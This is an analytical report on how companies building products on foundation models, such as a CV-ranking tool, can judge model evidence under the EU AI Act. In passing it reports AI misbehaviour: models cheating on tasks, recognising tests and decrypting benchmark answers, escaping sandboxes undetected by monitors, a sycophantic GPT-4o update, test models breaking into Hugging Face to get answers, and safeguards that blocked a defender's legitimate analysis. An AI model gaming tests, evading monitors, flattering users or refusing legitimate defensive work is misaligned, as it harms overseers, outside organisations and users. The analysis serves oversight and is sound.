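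In the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models on a set of tasks designed to elicit cheating, but it still exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task. A company that chose it for the first result could be disappointed by its work on ordinary programming tasks.

Developers have begun to measure how often awareness of a test affects a model's choices, but not in a form that customers can use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by the blogger cheema, discusses Anthropic's finding that such awareness shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is sound, because without that estimate a downstream provider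 cannot tell whether the audit is too favourable or too harsh.

Recognising a test can also distort a model's ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised the web research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is no evidence of how well the model would research a new question for a customer.

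#### What this means for products

For a simple product, such as one that ranks CVs, the model recognizing a test is probably a smaller problem than missing context. The model has little opportunity to cheat, and a test with real CVs in the tool's normal format looks much like ordinary work. The maker should still send the two versions of a paired CV in separate requests, because two identical careers under different names are an obvious clue to a bias test.

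Agents that work for hours with many tools are a greater concern. Testers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The previous best was about six minutes. If a model can do that much without writing it down, the absence of written suspicion is poor evidence that it did not suspect a test.

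The institute also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The testers had also switched off the model's safeguards. These figures measure what a model can do when told to escape, not how often a commercial agent would try. Still, a downstream provider that can see only its agent's actions should not assume that a monitor will catch everything the developer's tests missed.

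The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses these problems. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, points out that signatories must minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming in a test. This rule, like the Code's other rules on evaluation, applies only to systemic risks, so it would not cover a model that treated applicants more carefully during a bias test than in real use.

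### Building tests from real use

One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and simulates how a new model would behave in use. This should make the test more representative and harder for the model to recognise as a test. The method suits a large developer with millions of conversations, but a company launching its first product has none. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, propose public chat records as a complement to hand-written tests. These records would help the maker of a general assistant more than the maker of a CV tool, because few public chats will resemble a recruiter's requests.

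There is some evidence that results on realistic tests predict performance in real use. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures into tests and found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. It rebuilt other safeguards at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement in production the tests predicted.

Across the different kinds of evidence, results held best when the test closely resembled the use:

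| Result in the test | Change of situation | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Members of the public use the model | No |
| Equal treatment in a bare hiring prompt | The prompt includes details about the employer | No |
| Little bias in word associations | Developers build an application on the model | Not reliably |
| Gender bias in a pronoun task | The same task with different instructions | Yes |
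| Refusals in English | Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese | Mostly, with large drops for a few models |
| Agents' responses to warnings and obstacles | Real work at OpenAI | No, they did better in real work |
| Improvement on tests based on incidents | Later work in production | Yes, according to OpenAI |

For the CV tool, a useful test would use the files applicants upload, in their original layouts and in every language the tool accepts. It would also use job descriptions and company texts from several employers, and the cut-offs those employers apply. The maker would then compare how often each group reaches the shortlist. If the test used different CVs for men and women, it would need about 3,800 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shortlisting rates of 10% and 12%, at the usual 5% significance level. Paired CVs would normally require fewer, because they remove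 most of the other differences between applicants.

In the last part of the test, recruiters would use the tool to choose whom to interview, and a control group would choose without it, so that the maker could see whether the tool improves decisions or only produces plausible rankings. Such a trial may be affordable. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. Recruiters would charge much more for their time, but a company that sells hiring software could still pay for a trial with a few dozen of them.

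## What evidence reaches downstream companies

The maker of the CV tool has to choose a model before it can run such a trial, and it will probably base its choice on documents the model developers wrote. Researchers have scored these documents, searched them for safety information and, in a few cases, compared them with non-public material. A large customer may get more information under a confidentiality agreement, but a start-up on a standard contract probably will not.

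### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its downstream use. Seven companies wrote a report on their own flagship model. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers collected the information themselves, using AI agents to help find it and manually checking everything the agents found.

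The average score was just under 41. IBM had the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14. The companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, whose models many AI agents run on, are all in the lower two groups. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses. This may be because business customers ask for more information or prefer suppliers that provide it. However, Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and is in the middle group.

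Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. If a developer does not publish which products use its model, the maker of the CV tool cannot find other hiring companies that might have met the same fault. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more on downstream matters such as usage policies. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model, but they do not show how well it performs permitted tasks.

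Most companies published test results, but they often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a customer cannot tell whether a model scored well because it can handle new material or because it had memorized the answers.

Developers with open-weight models score higher for transparency on average, but much of their lead comes from IBM. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a page from Stanford CRFM, the university centre that hosts the index, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight others in every part of the index. The published group averages imply overall scores of about 50 for the open-weight developers and about 35 for the others. Without IBM, the remaining four open-weight developers averaged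 about 39.

#### Reading the scores

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. The researchers also added companies such as xAI, and in 2024 every company they scored had written its own report. These differences probably explain only part of the fall. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

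The scores also do not measure compliance with the AI Act. The 13 models, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), all came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to meet the Act's documentation duties. Even then, a provider may privately send its customers the information in Annex XII and earn no points for it.

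For a company choosing a supplier, individual indicators are more useful than the total, because the total gives an organisation chart or a figure for water use the same weight as a log of changes to the model. The maker of the CV tool would do better to check whether the developer discloses which languages are in the training data, how it announces new versions, and whether customers get a compressed version of the model. A point on any of these means only that the developer published the information, which might show that the training data contains almost no Hungarian.

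### Model cards for open-weight models

A company that downloads an open-weight model may have no documentation except the model card, a page that describes what the model does and how its developer made it. Many such models fall under the Act's open-source exception, so their providers do not have to give downstream companies anything more.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. They looked for usage policies and licences, and searched the cards for words from a list of safety topics:

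| What they looked for | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Fields specific to safety | 376 |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 |
| At least one word about information security | 288 |
| At least one word about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | 256 |
| At least one word about harmful bias | 183 |

The word counts can overstate how many model cards discuss a risk. The search terms for information security include "capabilities" and "availability", and those for weapons include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertised a model's coding capabilities would count under both. "Bias" also means a kind of parameter in a neural network. The lack of a match is therefore more informative than a match. For 317 of the 500 models, the search found none of the words on the list for bias and discrimination.

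When cards mention safety, they often contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content. Chae and colleagues object that such warnings leave out how the developer tested the model, how it failed, and under what conditions its safeguards weaken. They do not count how many cards have this fault, but they found that the amount of safety documentation depended on the developer and had almost no relation to the number of downloads. These data do not support a small company's choice of a popular model on the assumption that others must have checked it.

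Important restrictions can also be missing from the card. Alibaba's Qwen models make up about 19% of the sample, and most of them use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Alibaba also has a separate usage policy that restricts high-risk uses, but the cards do not mention it. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anyone, because the licence already grants broad rights. Even so, a company building a hiring tool would want to know about the policy before choosing the model.

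#### A card about where a model came from

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card, with more emphasis on a model's origins than on its scores. These are its most relevant parts for the maker of the CV tool:

| Part of the card | What the developer would disclose | How the maker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage | The original model, and any other models that generated or judged training data | Look for known faults of those models |
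| Alignment | Whether people or another AI model gave feedback in training | Ask whose preferences the model learned |
| Observed behaviour | Responses to direct, reworded and role-play requests for harmful content, and any tests for demographic bias | Decide where to test first |
| Gaps | Known failures, and languages, tools or subjects nobody has tested | Test these itself |
| Notice on derivatives | A statement that the results apply only to this release | Repeat the tests after fine-tuning |

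The notice warns that safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivative models". A developer that fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update the card or replace it. Chae and colleagues argue for this rule but do not test it. The fine-tuning experiments of Qi, Fraser and others support it well. Those experiments also suggest that the recommended minimum after fine-tuning, a spot-check of key scenarios, is too light, because it could easily miss changes as small as some of those observed.

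The emphasis on origins is justified because a model can pick up unwanted traits from another model's data even after filtering. But the card makes numerical test results optional, which is a mistake for a company in the position of the CV tool's maker, because knowing that a model learned from another model's answers suggests where a bias might have come from but not whether the model has it.

Developers may not fill in the card honestly, because they have an interest in presenting their models well. Chae and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "safetywashing", in which companies publish figures that make them look safe without making the model any safer. They suggest outside audits and checks by the websites that host models. They also report that documentation tends to become detached from a model as people modify it and pass it on, so a company that downloads a later version may find a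 card that describes the original.

### Few published methods for whole products

If the documents give little detail, the maker needs methods for testing how the model and the rest of the tool work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, by Davis, Martin and Moon, reviews the research literature for such methods. The reviewers searched six databases in November 2024 for work on AI audits, added papers from their own collection, and screened 4,259 documents. They kept the 58 that treated connections as central to an audit, whether between parts of a system, between a system and its surroundings, or between several systems.

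Thirty-eight of the 58, or 65.5%, proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Seven dealt with hiring, and 17 with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Very few examined the qualities that matter most when a company assembles a product from several suppliers' parts:

| Quality | Documents out of 58 | An example in the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility, or whether connected parts work together | 6 | The program that extracts text from a CV passes every column to the model |
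| Completeness, or whether a process has all the parts it needs | 5 | The tool can handle qualifications from every country its applicants come from |
| Oversight, or who has the authority to decide | 4 | A recruiter can overrule the ranking, and knows it |

Some audits were narrower than their descriptions. DeGrave and colleagues described their work as an audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity. In 2021 Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring platform Pymetrics but covered only one product because they could not get access to the rest. Outside suppliers assisted in only 15 of the 58 audits and led none. Model providers and the companies building on their models rarely worked together to trace a fault through the supply chain.

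The review's search is two years old and covered only documents in English, mainly from academic databases. It excluded ISO and IEEE standards. Software companies routinely test how components fit together without calling it an audit or publishing the results, so the review is evidence of a shortage of published methods, not of how much testing companies do. The figures it takes from Rismani and colleagues (2025) on how few responsible-AI measures target the full system don't show how much testing companies do either. They are shares of measures, and a company might use one system-level measure every day and never use most of the others.

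Still, the shortage is a practical problem for the maker of the CV tool. A large company can develop its own tests, but a small one needs a method that others have already tried, and there are very few for hiring tools built on general-purpose models.

### What outside reviewers saw and customers could not

A developer's own safety case should be the best evidence it can offer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in redacted form in August, is one of the more detailed public examples. In the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic defends eight claims, each with its own argument, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not detected is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

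METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed this section of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

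A conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is weak, but the weakness matters to anyone who relies on the conclusion later. An argument based on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next release, so a customer that buys a newer model cannot assume the July result still applies.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated how good the monitoring was. The customer could see that passages were missing but had no way to tell whether they supported or weakened the argument.

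The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, also had limited evidence. They relied solely on the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check it against the underlying test records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions, but readers know this only because METR disclosed it.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately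 support its conclusion. These reviews all concern one developer, so they don't show how well other companies' reports would do in a similar review.

Even a complete and well-argued version would have provided little evidence about the CV tool, because none of the eight claims is about accuracy or fairness in ordinary products. The arguments concern catastrophic harm and focus mainly on Anthropic's internal use of its models, which the company considers a more likely source of such harm than customers' use.

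### What practitioners say they rely on

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about how their organisations assess AI. Each structured interview lasted about an hour. The participants worked in areas such as data analysis, security, product design and customer support, and the researchers listed which of them had raised each concern:

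| Concern | Participants out of 15 |
|---|---|
| It is hard to explain what AI models do | 13 |
| Companies rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| Companies rely too much on good faith and assumptions | 11 |
| They must have "blind faith" in third parties' compliance | 10 |
| There are too few tools for assessing AI | 8 |
| Nobody tests systematically for bias | 6 |
| The specific effect of the AI Act is unclear | 5 |

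The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so these numbers do not show how common each concern is in the industry. They did not interview machine learning engineers, who might know about tests that their colleagues in marketing or support had never heard of. The interviews took place before the Commission could enforce model providers' duties, and the Act may since have improved the information that companies receive.

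The complaint about blind faith is still notable because 13 of the 15 participants worked for companies with at least 500 employees, which should be better placed than start-ups to demand answers from a supplier. If their staff feel they have to take compliance on trust, smaller customers are unlikely to be doing better, although this study did not set out to compare them.

Certificates may not give downstream companies the evidence they need. Two participants, both in IT infrastructure or security, described financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance. Two wanted certifications to be based on measurements. The maker of the CV tool might collect a certificate from each of its suppliers and still have no measurements of how the model treats applicants.

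### Secrecy, security and cost

Trade secrecy is a serious reason for developers not to publish their training data and methods, which competitors could copy. It is a much weaker reason to withhold results on common uses. A competitor can exploit little from learning that a model ranks Hungarian CVs badly, and it could find that out by buying access and running the test. IBM's score of 95 is evidence that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do, though IBM may have less to lose than companies competing to build the most capable model.

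*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* gives examples from other industries where intellectual property has not prevented regulators and auditors from getting access. Under an international audit programme for medical devices, regulators have full access to the systems under audit, and IT auditors routinely see internal reports and performance data. These examples do not establish that every customer should see the same material. Secrecy can justify limiting who receives some of the evidence, but not withholding it from everyone.

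Security is a stronger objection to disclosure when the evidence describes safeguards. An attacker could use a detailed account of what a monitor misses. If test questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and spoil the test. Anthropic therefore had a legitimate reason to redact parts of its report, but the same redactions can hide a weak argument.

An independent reviewer can reduce this problem if the terms of the review let it report redactions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This right matters a lot to customers because they learn when the public argument is incomplete, even though they still cannot see the evidence.

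Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is not enough, because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. On this view, it is too early to say that auditors "verify" safety. Cotra is right about standards, since other researchers must see how a reviewer got from the evidence to the conclusion before they can agree on a method. A customer choosing a model this month needs less, and for that purpose a reviewer's opinion with clear terms is better than the developer's word alone.

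The objection that disclosure is burdensome depends more than the others on what companies are asked to disclose. The transparency index took its team a year for 13 companies, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which suggests that disclosure takes effort. Chae and colleagues also cite research on compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices, which often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that readers of a model card are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This is only partly convincing, because a start-up that buys access to a model may not employ anyone who can interpret a jailbreak success rate. The safety card from Chae and colleagues also runs to several pages, with dozens of boxes to tick.

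The field for untested areas may be both the most useful part of that card and the easiest to fill in. A developer could write there that it has not tested the model on CVs, in Hungarian, or with scanned documents. This would take a few minutes, reveal no trade secrets and, for ordinary uses like hiring, give little help to an attacker. The maker of the CV tool could then start with the tests the developer had not run.

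## Deployed systems and the first months of enforcement

Even if the maker of the CV tool ran every test its supplier left out, it could still meet problems that appear only in use. A supplier can change a model after the maker has tested it, or cut off access without notice. If many employers use tools built on the same model, those tools may also reject the same people. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel model providers to answer its questions, but in its first months of enforcement it has mostly dealt with a different kind of failure.

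### A model that changed after release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

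OpenAI had reviewed the update before release, but the review included no test for flattery. The company's prepared tests generally gave good results, and a small group of ordinary users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for the kind of answer users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

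This complicates the advice to test the finished product in real use. The trial with users was such a test, and it still misled OpenAI because it measured what people liked, and people tend to like flattery. A hiring tool could go wrong in the same way if its maker judges it by how satisfied recruiters are, because a model that agrees with their first impressions will score well.

#### Which products the update reached

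OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the change as an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It is less clear whether the update reached other companies' products.

Developers could use GPT-4o through the API under a dated name, such as the one for the version of 20 November 2024, which always pointed to the same model, or under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". According to an August 2024 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, "chatgpt-4o-latest" would point to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported during the rollout that it still did.

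A product that used the second name therefore probably became more flattering that weekend, although neither source confirms that developers received the faulty version. The changelog has no entry for the update, so developers would not have learned of it there. OpenAI recommended other models for most products, which should have limited the number of products affected.

The maker of the CV tool can avoid such surprises by using a dated version of the model, but only until the provider withdraws that version. OpenAI gave developers a preview of GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and announced on 14 April that it would withdraw the preview. Previews are an extreme case, but every toolmaker eventually has to move to a new version and repeat its tests.

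OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to treat faults such as unreliability as reasons to block a release, and to publish known limitations even for small updates. The last promise is the most useful to downstream providers. The Code of Practice probably would not require any of this for a flattering model, because its monitoring duties concern systemic risks.

### A company that lost access

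On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. Anthropic told Belo by email that automated systems had detected many signs of a breach of the usage policy, but did not say which rule Belo had broken. To appeal, Belo had to fill in an online form.

Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X. Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours and called the suspension a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the appeal or the bad publicity led it to restore the accounts.

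*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites the case as a failure of system integration and refers to Belo's "downstream accounts". But the press reports describe employees losing their own access to Claude, along with the integrations and past conversations they used in their daily work. In the Act's terms, Belo resembled a deployer more than a downstream provider, and neither report mentions customers losing a service. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about products built on a model.

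But a supplier could suspend a product's API account just as suddenly. If that happened to the CV tool on the closing date of a large recruitment campaign, all the employers using it would lose their rankings at the same time. A security specialist's CV, with its descriptions of hacking techniques, might help trigger the suspension. Tests of the model's accuracy could not predict such a suspension, because the fault would be in the supplier's system for policing its customers.

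Molina advised using more than one supplier, though he acknowledged that a second platform takes time and money to maintain. It would cost more for a high-risk product, because the maker would have to test the CV tool with both models and plan for both in its conformity assessment. A cheaper precaution is to make sure that recruiters have enough staff to read the CVs themselves if the ranking is unavailable.

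The Act gives a company in this position little help. Articles 25 and 53 require suppliers to provide information and assistance, but not to keep supplying the model. Any right to notice or a quick appeal has to come from the contract.

### When many tools reject the same person

Suppose five employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the tools make their errors independently, the probability that all five reject the same suitable person is:

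0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

That is one person in 100,000. If all five tools use one model and make identical errors, the figure is one person in ten.

The total number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but they are spread differently across applicants. With independent tools, about 41% of suitable applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but fewer than 1% are wrongly rejected three times or more. With identical tools, 90% are never wrongly rejected and 10% are rejected everywhere. Each employer sees an error rate of 10% either way, so it cannot detect the difference by checking its own tool.

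Real tools probably fall between these extremes. As a rough model, suppose that for a share *c* of applicants all five tools give the same result, and for the rest they err independently:

probability that all five reject = *c* × 0.1 + (1 − *c*) × 0.1⁵

In this model, *c* is also the correlation between the errors of any two tools.

| Correlation between two tools' errors | Suitable applicants rejected by all five, per 100,000 |
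|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | About 2,000 |
| 0.5 | About 5,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Even a weak correlation makes a large difference, but the exact figures depend on the model, since tools with the same pairwise correlation could overlap in different ways.

#### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models for different tools should reduce shared errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

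Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar mistakes. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, choosing different suppliers will give employers less protection against shared mistakes when they all buy the best available models.

The 60% figure covers only cases where both models have failed, so it is neither the probability that both fail nor the correlation in the table. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if a benchmark's answer key is mistaken, two good models may be counted as agreeing on an error when both are right. The models are at least a year old. Commercial tools add their own prompts, data and cut-offs, which could make their errors more or less alike.

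A national authority could directly measure the overlap in rejections by sending the same 1,000 test CVs and job description to several hiring tools and counting how many suitable applicants all of them reject. This would not require access to any model.

### What the Commission can now do

Under the Act, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the chapter on model providers, and the AI Office does the work. Articles 89 to 93 and Article 101 contain its main powers:

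| Article | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | The AI Office monitors model providers, and downstream providers can complain about them | A complaint must give reasons |
| 90 | The scientific panel of independent experts alerts the AI Office to a model | It suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the upper tier |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance |
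| 92 | The Commission evaluates a model, itself or through independent experts, and can request access to the model and its source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission requests compliance or safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | For safeguards, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
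| 101 | The Commission fines a provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. Article 101 also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

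Before August, the AI Office could engage with providers only informally. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in the first months of enforcement will influence whether providers take the Code seriously. The Office still uses the informal approach. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and Article 91 allows a structured dialogue before a formal request.

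The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Code does not make discrimination one of its four compulsory risks, so the AI Office may expect more than the Code's minimum. But this short announcement is weak evidence of how the AI Office would treat a biased hiring model, and it cannot extend the legal definition of systemic risk.

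#### How a downstream provider can complain

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model provider has infringed the Act. The complaint must include a point of contact for the model provider, the relevant facts, the provisions concerned, and the reasons for believing the provider broke them. The complainant can add evidence it gathered itself. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers.

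The maker of the CV tool would have a better case about missing information than about bias. If its supplier's documents did not mention that the model ranks Hungarian CVs unreliably, the maker could cite Article 53, which requires the documents to enable a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. It would have no such rule to cite in a complaint about the bias itself.

The maker also has commercial reasons to stay silent, because it depends on the company it would be reporting, and Article 89 does not protect it if that company ends the contract. The article also sets no deadline for a reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (November 2026), which addressed the draft procedures for AI systems, recommended stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Customers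 who report a model provider need the same protection.

Even in the EU, Belo could not have used this route as a downstream provider if its staff used Claude only for internal work. A job applicant cannot use it either, though Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about an infringement.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was not as simple as the title suggested. The requests indicated that the AI Office expected providers to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative where necessary, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under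 Article 55.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a summary by Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services, some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

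The requests show that the AI Office was willing to use its powers quickly. They have not been published in full, so it is unclear whether the Commission asked what providers tell their customers, which is the most important question for the maker of the CV tool.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The first requests came shortly after two serious incidents. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. The agent accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models that other businesses download.

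Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities in a closed environment, where they refused fewer requests than usual and ran without the filters it uses in products. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

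At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The incident undermines any claim that models of this kind cannot carry out complex attacks on real systems. It also shows that a model-level evaluation can harm outsiders before anyone builds a product on the model. It does not give customers grounds to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would attack other companies from inside an ordinary product, because OpenAI had removed safeguards and asked the models to attempt difficult attacks, and a second, more capable model took part.

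#### When safeguards block the victim

While investigating the attack, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. The suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

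The blocked requests were failures for Hugging Face, which urgently needed help, but a benchmark that counts refusals could score them as successes. Hugging Face advises choosing and checking a model that can run on one's own computers before an incident happens. For the CV tool, the equivalent would be to test whether filters block harmless CVs from people who work in fields such as security, medicine or policing.

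### What the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers took effect, Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 9 October it had formally requested information about the incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports more specific questions:

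- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what it knew about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The last question matters beyond the summer's incidents. If models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, much of the evidence in providers' risk reports will lose value, including in reports on models that have never caused an incident.

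#### Does the Act cover an accident during testing?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably puts the intrusion outside the Act's reporting rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies.

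The exclusion fits the research prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that Sol is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider must secure it and report serious incidents. If Sol was already on the market during the test, the test is hard to describe as pre-release. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks from developing a model, not only from selling it.

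The exception in Article 2(8) for testing in real-world conditions is of limited help to the Commission, because an accidental escape from a laboratory does not meet the definition of such testing. Article 3 defines it as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data.

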